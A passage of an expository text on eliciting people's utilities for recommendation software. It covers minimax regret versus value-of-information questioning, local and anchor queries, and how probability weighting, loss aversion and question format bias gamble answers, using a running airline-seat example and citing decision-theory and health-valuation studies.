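The regret figures also depend on the local value of 0.9. Had the traveller answered "no" to the third question, the software would have recommended the overnight ticket and reported a maximum loss of 1.3 points. If the correct local value were 0.6, the loss could be as large as 13 − 0.6 × 13 = 5.2 points. More questions about the weights would not reveal the error, since the procedure never rechecks the local values.

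### Worst cases and averages

Minimax regret can recommend an option that is not the best for any weight. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with five options, two features and one unknown weight. The recommended option scores 0.5 on the first feature and 0.3 on the second. It has the smallest maximum regret, 0.5, because each of the others falls further behind the best option at one extreme of the weight. A single comparison between two of the other options reduces the maximum regret to at most 0.07, so this recommendation needn't last long.

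Critics also find the criterion too cautious and object that the choice between two options can depend on which others are available. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues replied that it can be used without probabilities for what a new customer might want, and that it limits her loss in every case. They mentioned companies that wanted a guaranteed limit on how much more they might be spending on supplies than necessary.

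The main alternative assigns probabilities to the unknown numbers and chooses questions by their expected value of information. This is

(expected utility of the best option after the answer, averaged over the possible answers) − (expected utility of the best option now).

Suppose all values of a and b within their limits are equally likely. The daytime ticket is then worth 12 points on average and the overnight ticket 8.1. The first two questions in the table have no value, because the daytime ticket would still be better on average after either answer. For the third question, there is about a 20% chance that the traveller prefers the overnight window seat. The daytime ticket would then average 9.7 points and the overnight ticket 10.2, so switching would gain about 0.5 points. The question is therefore worth about 0.1 points. Software that subtracted 0.2 points per question for the traveller's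 effort would not ask it, although the regret calculation still shows a possible loss of 3.7.

I think the average is the better guide for a cheap purchase, if the probabilities are sensible.

 

### Leaving the local values uncertain as well

In later work, the software keeps an interval for each local value instead of assuming that the user supplies it exactly. It narrows the interval with local bound questions about whether the value v is above a given p. Each question is one step of the bisection search for an indifference point. The prizes are the best and worst combinations in the factor, and the conditioning set is held at its reference values. The software can stop as soon as more precision would not change its recommendation.

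*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* combines these with three other kinds of question. For a car with one factor for colour and doors and another for doors and power, they might look like this:

| Question | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Local comparison | With 280 horsepower, a red two-door or a blue four-door? | The order of two local values |
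| Local bound | With 280 horsepower, a blue four-door for certain, or a 60% chance of your favourite colour and doors and a 40% chance of your least favourite? | Whether a local value is above 0.6 |
| Anchor comparison | The reference car with your favourite colour and doors, or with your favourite doors and power? | The order of two anchor values |
| Anchor bound | The reference car with your favourite colour and doors for certain, or a 60% chance of the best possible car and a 40% chance of the worst? | Whether an anchor value is above 0.6 |

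The first two are local queries, and the last two are global queries because they compare full outcomes.

With uncertain local values, the utility contains products of two unknowns, a range and a local value, which an ordinary linear program can't handle. But because the range is never negative, the software can first find the local values that most favour the rival option and then multiply the result by the range, provided each answer about local values concerns only one factor. In the two-ticket example, if we know only that the local value of the aisle is between 0.8 and 1, the overnight ticket could be worth as much as 1 × 13 = 13 points. The maximum regret of the daytime ticket is then 13 − 8 = 5 instead of 3.7.

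The same calculation helps the software choose the next question. Among the local values that affect the current recommendation and its strongest rival, the software favours those with wide intervals in factors with large ranges. It therefore asks few questions about attributes that hardly matter, unlike the 2001 procedure.

### Tests with simulated customers

In the 2005 car-rental test, asking 50 local bound questions chosen by their expected value of information at least halved the error. Braziunas and Boutilier tried three kinds of starting beliefs about the local values, with 30 simulated customers for each. The starting error was about 13% when all local values were equally likely, but only slightly above 2% when the beliefs followed a bell-shaped curve, so halving it removed much more error in the first case. After 20 to 30 questions, on average, no single question had any expected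 value left, and the software picked the rest at random.

In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues had 45 simulated customers answer bound questions about the factor scores in a similar car-rental problem. The maximum regret started at 18% of the best utility and fell below 2% after 80 questions. The successful method was to ask about the current recommendation and its strongest rival. Always halving the widest interval worked poorly because it wasted questions on combinations that no available car had.

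*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2007) tested elicitation strategies with both the local values and the anchors uncertain. It used the car-rental problem and a list of 186 apartments with eight attributes, and averaged the results over 20 simulated users. On the car problem, the strategies that used local bound questions reduced the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Comparisons alone helped mainly in the first ten or so questions. Only the strategies that included global questions reduced the maximum regret to zero.

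These results support starting with easy comparisons, continuing with local bounds, and asking about whole outcomes only if the remaining regret is too large. The simulated users in all three tests answered without error, so the results don't show whether people can answer the questions.

There is some evidence from human participants on eliciting the weights. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants to compare the overall results of policies for allocating donor hearts, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness. Each participant answered about 40 questions on average. The comparisons involved no gambles, and the model assumed that utility changes linearly with each result, so there were no local value functions to elicit.

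### What a wrong answer does

Suppose the traveller misreads the question about the two flights and says she prefers the overnight window seat. The software then takes b to be larger than a, recommends the overnight ticket and reports a maximum loss of 1.3 points. Her actual loss is 12 − 9 = 3 points.

Both the 2005 and the 2006 methods avoid any question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. This reduces the number of questions, but it also means the software cannot detect a mistaken answer. Viappiani and Boutilier describe the difficulty of handling such errors as the main limitation of regret-based elicitation.

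One remedy is to draw weaker conclusions from each answer. Zilberstein and colleagues allow a margin of error δ, so choosing one option over another implies only that the chosen option is no more than δ worse. With a margin of 2 points, the traveller's mistaken answer means that a is at most b + 2, which is true of her actual weights. The software still recommends the overnight ticket, but now calculates the ticket's maximum regret as 15 − 0.9 × 13 = 3.3, and her loss of 3 is within that limit. However, correct answers also rule out less, so the software needs more of them.

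Another remedy is to assume that a limited number of answers are wrong, without knowing which. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes a 2013 method of this kind, in which the computer may reverse some past answers. The paper's own procedure, however, assumes no errors.

Neither remedy is designed for someone who answers carefully but doesn't maximize expected utility. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example in which the software assumes expected utility, but the person follows cumulative prospect theory, an alternative account of choice under risk. The software then excludes her true preferences based on her answers, even though she has made no mistake.

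## Probability weighting and loss aversion in gamble answers

People can answer gambles carefully and still misstate their utilities, because they depart from expected utility in systematic ways. They give unequal weight to equal changes in probability, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. In most gambles, both tendencies raise the answer.

If the traveller is on an overnight flight with her bag under the seat in front, the correct local value of the aisle seat is 0.5.

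### The certainty effect

In Allais's draw with 100 tickets, many people will give up one winning ticket for a larger prize if that lowers their chance of winning from 34% to 33%, but not if it lowers the chance from 100% to 99%. The extra weight people give to a sure result is called the certainty effect.

It also appears among professionals, and when no percentages are stated. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 156 money managers to choose between prospects that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most managers (68%) chose the sure $25,000. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% chose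 the option that could pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers chose the $25,000 option in the first problem and the $75,000 option in the second, which violates the independence axiom. Among 98 Stanford students who faced similar choices about a football game, 46% made the same pair of choices.

In a standard gamble, the traveller may therefore demand better odds than her utilities justify before giving up a guaranteed aisle seat.

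### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 and revised in 1992, explains the certainty effect with a weighting function w. A person who regards both prizes as gains values a lottery at

w(p) · u(best) + (1 − w(p)) · u(worst).

Tversky and Kahneman used the function

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, w(p) = p and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If γ is somewhat below 1, the curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so a change from 99% to 100% matters much more than one from 33% to 34%.

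Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated γ, the curvature parameter of the probability weighting function, from 25 graduate students, who chose between lotteries and lists of sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

In one seat gamble, a traveller's local values are 1 for the window, 0.5 for the aisle and 0 for the middle seat. She is indifferent between the aisle and the gamble when w(p) = 0.5. At p = 0.65, the numerator of the weighting function is 0.65^0.61 = 0.769. The bracket in the denominator is 0.769 + 0.527 = 1.296, which is 1.530 when raised to the power 1/0.61. The weight is 0.769/1.530 = 0.503, so she is indifferent at just under 65%. An interviewer who treats her answer as a utility records about 0.65 instead of 0.5.

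The direction of the error depends on the value. With γ = 0.61, the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at about 0.34, and people overweight probabilities below that point. If the aisle's correct value were 0.2, she would accept a gamble with a 12% chance of the window, and the interviewer would record too low a value.

### Loss aversion

Prospect theory also assumes that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, the result they treat as neutral. This point is unrelated to the reference outcome of a GAI model. Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, by a factor λ. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the median student would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the gamble also gave a 50% chance of winning at least $202. The median estimate of λ was 2.25.

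A traveller can see a loss in a gamble over seats even though no money is lost. The guaranteed aisle seat stays on offer while the interviewer changes the lottery, so she may start to treat that seat as hers. The window then looks like a gain and the middle seat like a loss. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, proposed a shift of this kind to explain inconsistent answers in four experiments. They found that random error could also bias utilities, but not in the pattern they had observed.

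If the aisle has local value v, the window is a gain of 1 − v and the middle seat a loss of v. Without any probability weighting, the traveller is indifferent when

p(1 − v) = λ(1 − p)v.

With v = 0.5, this gives p = λ/(1 + λ) = 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. Loss aversion raises the answer for every value between 0 and 1, unlike probability weighting.

With both effects, the condition becomes

w⁺(p) · (1 − v) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · v,

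where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. The median estimates give these answers:

| Correct local value | Weighting alone | Loss aversion alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

At 0.2 the two effects partly cancel, but from the middle of the scale upwards they reinforce each other.

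An error of this size can change a recommendation. The window, aisle and middle seats are worth 11, 6 and 1 points to the traveller. If she answers 0.79, the software values the aisle seat at 1 + 0.79 × 10 = 8.9 points. It would then recommend the aisle seat over a ticket with a 70% chance of a window seat and a 30% chance of a middle seat. That ticket is worth 8 points on average, 2 more than the aisle seat is actually worth to her.

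### The 2001 correction and its tests

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed to calculate utilities from the answers with prospect theory instead of expected utility. For a standard gamble whose sure result is the reference point, the condition above rearranges to

v = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)].

Correcting gamble answers with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates changes 0.5 to 0.29, 0.7 to 0.42, 0.8 to 0.51 and 0.9 to 0.65. In the 2001 experiment, such corrections removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and questions that ask for a sure amount. The three researchers recommended them for cases where an interviewer can't resolve the biases with the person.

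In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) had 65 economics students in Murcia value two health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. One method was the usual standard gamble, with full health and death as the outcomes. Another had no sure option and compared a 35% chance of the health state with a chance r of full health, with death otherwise in both gambles. Under expected utility, the value of the state is r/0.35 when a student is indifferent between the two.

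For 24 years in the milder state, the median answer to the standard gamble was 0.68, while the median r of 0.17 gives a value of 0.49. So the estimate was about 0.2 higher when one option was certain.

The 2001 correction reverses the gap between the two medians and widens it. With death as the reference point in the question without a sure option, it lowers 0.68 to 0.40 and raises 0.49 to 0.70. There were 60 comparisons across both states, three durations and all pairs of methods. Under expected utility, 44 of them showed significant differences, and the correction with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates reduced this to 33. Choosing the parameters that made each student's answers agree best reduced it to 15, but that procedure had four adjustable parameters for every five utilities, so much of the improvement may come from its flexibility.

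The students' median fitted loss aversion was between 1.5 and 2.1, not far from 2.25, but they weighted probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's students had. If we correct the standard gamble for loss aversion alone, by dividing the odds p/(1 − p) by 2.25, the answer of 0.68 becomes 0.49, which matches the value from the question without a sure option. Across all six combinations of state and duration, the two medians then differ by at most 0.08, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 before. This calculation isn't conclusive, because it uses medians from one group of students, but it gives some reason to trust the loss-aversion part of the standard correction more than the weighting part.

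Health researchers have also applied corrections to time trade-offs as well as standard gambles, as in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004).

### Questions without a sure option

An interviewer can change the questions instead of correcting the answers. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) suggested comparing lotteries only with other lotteries, to reduce the certainty effect. The traveller could compare a 35% chance of the aisle with a chance r of the window, with the middle seat as the other result in both. If the aisle's value is 0.5, she should be indifferent at r = 17.5%.

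This works for a short list of seats, but it doesn't remove probability weighting. With γ = 0.61 and the middle seat as her reference point, she would answer about 8.5%, and the interviewer would record 0.085/0.35 = 0.24. The students in Murcia seem to have given such small probabilities much less weight than this, so the method worked better for them than the 1992 estimates suggest.

The trade-off method removes the weights altogether. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, designed it for outcomes such as money or years of life. Suppose an airline decides a passenger's refund by tossing a coin. She compares these two offers:

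| Offer | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $50 |
| B | X | $20 |

Say she is indifferent when X is $140. The interviewer now raises the $100 to $140 and asks again, and this time she needs $190. Let π be the weight she gives to heads, whatever it is. Her two answers mean that

π · [u(140) − u(100)] = (1 − π) · [u(50) − u(20)]

π · [u(190) − u(140)] = (1 − π) · [u(50) − u(20)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(140) − u(100) = u(190) − u(140). The step from $100 to $140 is worth as much to her as the step from $140 to $190. The interviewer doesn't need to know π, so an event of unknown probability could replace the coin. The argument does require π to be the same in both questions, which holds under prospect theory if all the amounts are gains and heads always pays more than tails.

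Wakker and Deneffe acknowledged that the method usually takes a few more questions and uses more complex lotteries. The passenger has to consider four amounts at a time, and finding one midpoint requires two indifferences, whereas comparing a sure amount with an even gamble requires one. Each question also contains her previous answer, so a mistake carries over to the next step.

The extra effort can separate caution about risk from the utilities themselves. Wakker and Deneffe tried the method with years of life on 54 students and medical residents. They also tried it with money. People were more cautious with years of life than with money, but the utility curves had a similar shape. The additional caution, which a standard gamble would have included in the utilities, therefore seems to come from departures from expected utility.

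*A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2008) simplifies the measurement by using the same probability in every lottery over gains. The analyst then has to estimate only one probability weight for gains, along with the person's utility curve. Losses need one more weight, and a final question gives the loss aversion coefficient λ. The procedure takes 10 to 12 indifferences and about 15 minutes. In a test with 48 graduate students, it reproduced the usual findings of prospect theory, but the analyst has to assume a particular shape for the utility curve.

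The two methods, like certainty equivalence, cannot value the aisle seat directly. An interviewer could measure the traveller's probability weights with money and use them to correct her answers about seats, but people's weights change with the subject. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (Hines, 2011) cites a comparison in which people distorted probabilities more in medical decisions than in decisions about money.

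### Software for people who weight probabilities

Hines also examined what happens when software that minimizes regret uses such answers without correcting them. He considered choices between two lotteries. One gives the best outcome with probability p and an intermediate outcome otherwise, and the other gives a second intermediate outcome with probability p′ and the worst outcome otherwise. For each pair of probabilities, he searched for utilities that would lead the software to recommend the wrong lottery while reporting no possible loss.

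Hines found such utilities for 44% of the pairs, using values of γ within one standard deviation of a published average. The loss reached 0.215 on a scale from 0 to 1. With values up to three standard deviations away, it reached 0.444. Hines was looking for the worst cases, so these figures don't measure how often a real customer would get bad advice. They do show that a reported maximum regret of zero doesn't rule out a loss if the customer weights probabilities.

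His alternative, the Gamble Equivalence Method, starts by finding the customer's value of p*, the probability whose weight is half the weight of 1 − p*. Someone who doesn't distort probabilities has p* = 1/3. With Tversky and Kahneman's function and γ = 0.61, p* is about 0.24. The customer can then state the amount v that makes a 76% chance of v as good as a 24% chance of $80, where each gamble otherwise pays nothing. The weight on v is twice the weight on $80, so the utility of v is half that of $80. Further questions of the same kind halve the remaining intervals.

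Hines tested the method on simulated customers with 50 outcomes and 25 options each. After a few preliminary questions, ten choices were usually enough to find p*. Reducing the maximum regret to 0.01 then took 10 to 18 questions on average, depending on how the software chose them. The fastest rule assumed that utility curves have a simple shape. When the curves were completely irregular, it did not finish for any customer within 100 questions.

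These questions are also harder than the yes-or-no questions of a bisection search because the customer has to name an amount, although the software could split each question into several simpler choices. The method needs outcomes that vary continuously and have no upper limit, which again excludes seats. It treats every outcome as a gain, so it doesn't deal with loss aversion. If p* is 1/3, however, the software can go back to ordinary standard gambles. This could often be the case for people who know a subject well, since Hines cites evidence that they distort probabilities less.

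### Average corrections and individual travellers

A correction based on medians assumes that the traveller resembles the median student. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) lists published estimates of the loss-aversion factor from 1.43 to 4.8, partly because researchers define it differently. If the aisle's correct value is 0.5 and only loss aversion distorts the answers, a traveller with a factor of 1.43 answers 0.59 and one with a factor of 4.8 answers 0.83. Correcting both answers with the median factor of 2.25 gives 0.39 and 0.68.

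Some people need no correction, or one in the opposite direction. In one of the studies that Abdellaoui and colleagues review, 33% of the subjects were loss averse and 24% gave more weight to gains than to losses. If the traveller has neither bias, her answer of 0.5 is right, and the full 2001 correction lowers it to 0.29. The software then values the aisle seat at 3.9 points instead of 6, so it would advise her to exchange a guaranteed aisle seat for a ticket with a 40% chance of a window seat and a 60% chance of a middle seat, which is worth 5 points.

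The standard weighting function also fits people's weights rather loosely. Hines cites a finding that it explains only 39% of the variation in how those weights depart from the stated probabilities.

The reference point is a further source of doubt, because the interviewer can't observe it. Suppose the traveller has exactly the median parameters. Her answer for an aisle seat worth 0.5 still depends on the seat she takes as neutral:

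| Seat she treats as neutral | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Middle | 0.65 |
| Aisle | 0.79 |
| Window | 0.43 |

If she had expected to get a window seat, both the aisle and the middle seat feel like losses. Loss aversion then affects both options equally and cancels, so only the probability weighting for losses remains. Her answer of 0.43 is already too low, and correcting it as if the aisle were neutral would lower it further.

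Researchers also disagree about how common loss aversion is. Harrison and Swarthout report in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that most of their subjects did not treat a result described as a loss as one, but subtracted it from the money they had received at the start and looked at what they would end up with. Others have concluded that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* replies that such tests may fail to separate loss aversion from differences in how people weight the probabilities of gains and losses. This dispute matters for the traveller because a seat on a single flight is a small stake, but none of these experiments involved anything like seats.

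### Distortion or difficulty

A newer explanation is that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of the task. Few people can tell exactly what a 95% chance of $100 is worth to them, and those who are unsure may settle on a value nearer the middle of the range. Someone who starts from the expected value and moves a fifth of the way to $50 would value a 5% chance at $14 and a 95% chance at $86. The medians in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment were $14 and $78. The same rule predicts $50 for a 50% chance, but the median student valued it at only $36, so some real caution about risk seems to remain in these data.

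The students' individual answers were noisy. When they valued the same lottery again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman had to combine many answers before the differences between people became clear.

It matters whether uncertainty or probability weighting explains the answers, because the two can call for opposite corrections. Tversky and Kahneman asked for amounts of money, but a standard gamble asks for a probability. A traveller who values a seat at 0.8, but is unsure and moves her answer a fifth of the way towards 0.5, would say 0.74. With probability weighting alone, she would say 0.95. The standard correction for weighting would lower the 0.74 to about 0.56, although it should be raised to 0.8. An interviewer who suspects that the traveller is unsure would do better to explain the question again and repeat it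 later than to apply a formula.

### What a correction assumes about the traveller

Most of these researchers accept expected utility as the standard for good decisions and prospect theory as a description of how people answer. Wakker and Deneffe point out that eliciting utilities is a descriptive task even when the purpose is to give advice. On this view, correcting the traveller's answers for probability weighting and loss aversion recovers her preferences about the seats, because both effects come from how she handled the question.

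That is fairly convincing for probability weighting. Hardly anyone would insist, after thinking about it, that going from 99% to 100% should count many times as much as going from 33% to 34%. It is less convincing for loss aversion. If the traveller gives up a guaranteed aisle seat and ends up in a middle seat, she may regret it all night. That regret is part of her flight, so a formula that removes it replaces her preference with the one the theory prescribes.

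An interviewer can investigate this by adding a coin toss. Suppose a respondent prefers a certain aisle seat to a 70% chance of a window seat and a 30% chance of a middle seat. With the coin toss, she gets a middle seat on tails and whichever option she picked on heads. She is now choosing between a 50% chance of the aisle and a 35% chance of the window, with a middle seat otherwise. The independence axiom requires her to favour the aisle again. If she favours the window, the interviewer can show her the two choices side by side and ask whether she wants to change either.

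She may decide that she overrated the aisle, in which case a lower value is her own correction. Or she may stand by both choices because she likes to know where she will sit. A higher value for the aisle would not represent that preference, since the software would apply that value even when the aisle is only a possibility. The model would need another attribute for whether she knows her seat in advance, and she would have to answer more questions about it.

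## How the way of asking changes the answer

An interviewer can check a traveller's stated utility for an aisle seat only by comparing it with the traveller's other answers. Expected utility theory makes such checks possible because it implies that many different questions should lead to the same number, but in experiments they often lead to different ones. For local value functions, the most important comparison is between valuing a whole flight directly and valuing its seat locally and then rescaling the result.

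### Asking for a probability or an amount

The passenger found a sure refund of $40 as good as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. If the interviewer later asks what chance of $100 is as good as $40 for sure, the passenger should say 50%. Probability weighting doesn't change this, because 50% has the same weight in both questions.

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker asked people linked questions of this kind about gains and losses. Some people named a sure amount first and a probability later, and others did the reverse. The size of the inconsistencies depended strongly on how cautious the first answer was. By their explanation, the passenger comes to see the $40 as hers, and the usual loss aversion then raises her answer from 50% to 69%. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* had already reported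 that people generally appear more willing to take risks when they name amounts than when they name probabilities.

The experiment in Murcia with five methods shows roughly how much the method changes the answer. The table gives the median answers for 24 years in the milder health state, with death as the other result of every lottery. In the last column, each year of life has equal value.

| Options compared | What the students adjusted | Median answer | Value of the state |
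|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years in the state for sure, or a chance of 24 healthy years | the chance | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Years in the state for sure, or the same lottery | years in the state | 27 | 0.60 |
| 24 years in the state for sure, or the same chance of healthy years | healthy years | 28 | 0.79 |
| A 35% chance of 24 years in the state, or a chance of 24 healthy years | the chance | 0.17 | 0.49 |
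| A 35% chance of 24 years in the state, or a 35% chance of healthy years | healthy years | 11 | 0.46 |

The second and third questions used each student's own answer to the first, so both should have produced 24 years. Bleichrodt and colleagues could not explain the 28 years with any of the theories they tested. They suggested that people pay more attention to whichever quantity they answer in. They also cite an experiment in which the value of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure. A bisection search can narrow an answer to within 0.03, but that precision is of little use when another format would have changed the answer by 0.2 or more.

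### The probability in the question

When people name amounts, the interviewer has to choose the lottery's probability. McCord and de Neufville objected in *Lottery Equivalents* that this choice affects the utilities. In *Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, Bleichrodt (2001) calculated the effect for someone who weights probabilities with Tversky and Kahneman's function and γ = 0.61. The amount that the interviewer records as having utility 0.5 has a true utility of 0.76 if every lottery gives a 10% chance of the better prize, 0.42 if the chance is 50%, and 0.09 if it is 90%.

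*Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005) reports such a difference in an experiment with money. Lotteries with a one-third chance of the larger amount gave utilities that agreed with those from the trade-off method and with people's direct judgments of how strongly they preferred one amount to another. Lotteries with a two-thirds chance did so only after the researchers corrected for probability weighting. This fits the usual weighting curve, which leaves one third almost unchanged at 0.34 but reduces two thirds to 0.51.

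McCord and de Neufville raised two further objections to the standard techniques. Interviewers often use one answer in the next question, which carries any bias forward and can magnify it. They also keep changing the prizes, which changes the range of results and the reference point. Local gambles followed by scaling have both weaknesses.

Besides comparing lotteries only with lotteries, McCord and de Neufville therefore used the same prizes in every question and never based one question on the answer to another. To value an overnight flight in an aisle seat with the bag under the seat in front, the traveller would choose r so that a 50% chance of that flight and a chance r of her best flight were equally good to her. Both lotteries would otherwise give her worst flight. The correct answer is r ≈ 13%, which gives the overnight flight a value of 6/23, or about 0.13/0.5 = 0.26.

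Some evidence supports avoiding sure options. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility described choices accurately away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of subjects. In Murcia, the values from the two methods without a sure option did not differ significantly. However, Oliver (2005), in *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes*, found some inconsistency in answers to these questions too. Dividing by the stated probability also enlarges errors. An error of 0.05 in the traveller's answer becomes an error of 0.10 in the utility with a 50% chance, and 0.14 with a 35% chance. If every question uses the same fixed prizes, she also has to compare whole flights each time, so the interviewer gives up the short questions that made local gambles attractive.

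### Starting points and search routines

The traveller may not have an exact indifference point. Suppose that for the aisle seat on an overnight flight, she clearly prefers the lottery when the chance of a window is above 60% and the sure seat when it is below 45%, but can't decide in between. Titration down from 100% would then stop at about 60%, and titration up from 0% at about 45%. Ping-pong would find both ends of the range. Because the window and middle seats are 10 points apart on this flight, the direction of titration would change the aisle's utility by about 1.5 points, even though she has made no mistake.

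The numbers people see can also influence their answers. In *Bias in Utility Assessments*, Johnson and Schkade (1989) gave subjects explicit starting values, which could change the size and direction of the bias. Subjects who used rules of thumb were more biased than those who weighted the prizes by their probabilities. In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues found that the sure amount people judged equal to a lottery depended strongly on which amounts they could choose from. An interviewer who offers the traveller only chances between 50% and 100% may therefore get a higher answer than one who offers the full range, even if both lists include the answer she would have given unprompted.

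Interviewers can avoid suggesting numbers by asking people to name the indifference point themselves, which is called matching. *How to measure discount rates?* compares matching with two series of choices, one in a fixed order and one that adapted to earlier answers. The choices were between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, not between gambles. People found choices easier to understand than matching, and their choices better predicted real behaviour such as smoking. But the size and order of the options affected the results, and the adaptive series had no consistent advantage over the fixed one. If the same is true of gambles, bisection reduces the number of questions without making the answers more accurate. Yes-or-no questions still seem preferable to asking for a probability outright, provided the interviewer varies the starting point.

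### One flight valued in two ways

The correct utility of the traveller's overnight flight with an aisle seat and the bag under the seat in front is 6/23, or about 0.26. The interviewer can find this utility directly, with one gamble between her best and worst flights, or by chaining three gambles. In the chain, one local gamble is between the overnight window and middle seats, and the other two place those seats between her best and worst flights.

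For a traveller who maximizes expected utility, both routes give 0.26. The table also shows the answers of two travellers, each with one bias. The first weights probabilities with γ = 0.61 and sees both prizes as gains. The second doesn't weight probabilities but treats the sure flight as her reference point and has a loss-aversion factor of 2.25. Her bag is under the seat in front on all three overnight flights.

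| Question | No bias | Probability weighting | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, between the best and worst flights | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Aisle, between the window and the middle | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Window, between the best and worst flights | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Middle, between the best and worst flights | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Aisle, from the last three answers | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

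The final row uses unrounded answers. With probability weighting, the flight comes out at 4.6 points in the direct gamble and 9.1 in the chained one, though it is worth 6. People overweight small probabilities, which makes the direct answer too low. The chained value is too high because the traveller exaggerates both the aisle's position between the other two seats and the value of the window.

This can change a recommendation. A ticket with a 30% chance of her best flight and a 70% chance of her worst is worth 6.9 points, which is slightly more than the direct value of the overnight aisle seat but less than its chained value. Software would therefore recommend the ticket if it used the direct value and the aisle seat if it used the chained value.

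Whether chaining raises or lowers a value depends on where the values lie. In an example from Bleichrodt, someone with the same weighting function values a health state at 0.47 and a worse state at 0.26. Her direct answers are 0.60 and 0.20. When the worse state replaces death as the bad prize, she accepts a 24% chance of full health, so the chained value is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.20 = 0.39. Chaining lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.39 here because the better prize is still full health and the state being valued is fairly close to the worse prize.

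### Direct and chained gambles in health research

Health researchers chain gambles to value minor or temporary illnesses, and they have compared chained with direct values many times. Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982), in *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine*, and Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues (1995) both found that chained values were higher. The first group suggested that the wording of the gambles mattered, or that some people considered certain states worse than death. The second suggested that the description of the severe state used as a prize had influenced the patients' answers.

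Bleichrodt tried to remove two of the possible causes. He asked 66 health economics students to value four health states against full health and death, and to value three of those states against full health and another of the states instead of death. The seven gambles came in random order. The students could give a range of probabilities for which they found the choice hard, and each question showed the chance of failure beside the chance of success so that they wouldn't overlook it. Among the 62 students he analysed, the chained values were still significantly higher for all three states.

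Correcting for probability weighting made the gap wider. The gap stopped being systematic only when γ was 3.34, which is far above the usual estimates of 0.56 to 0.71 and high enough to reverse the normal shape of the weighting curve. Probability weighting of the kind in the flight example therefore can't explain these results, although the chained value is also higher in that example.

Loss aversion is a better explanation. Let x be the correct value of a state, y the value of the state that replaces death, and v the position of x between y and full health. The distances from full health multiply:

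1 − x = (1 − v)(1 − y).

A person with loss-aversion factor λ gives an answer p to the direct gamble that satisfies

1 − p = (1 − x) / [1 + (λ − 1)x].

Each of the two chained gambles has the same form, with v or y in place of x, so the chained value c satisfies

1 − c = (1 − x) / ([1 + (λ − 1)v] × [1 + (λ − 1)y]).

The second denominator exceeds the first by λ(λ − 1)vy, so the chained value is higher whenever λ is above 1 and the two states lie strictly between death and full health.

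Bleichrodt also suggested an explanation that doesn't involve losses. People may start from the 100% chance of the sure option and not adjust far enough down. This error enters a chained value twice, but a direct gamble only once. For example, if the correct values of two states are 0.6 and 0.2, and every answer is a tenth of the way from the correct answer to 1, the direct answer for the better state is 0.64 and the chained value is 0.68.

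Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, simplified the outcomes to years of life in full health. He interviewed 30 people, mostly students. They imagined a condition that would leave them, say, ten more years to live, and marked the smallest chance of success at which they would accept a treatment that could give them more years but might leave them with fewer or kill them at once. Forty years had a value of 1 and immediate death a value of 0. The medians were:

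| Sure outcome | Direct | Better prize replaced | Worse prize replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
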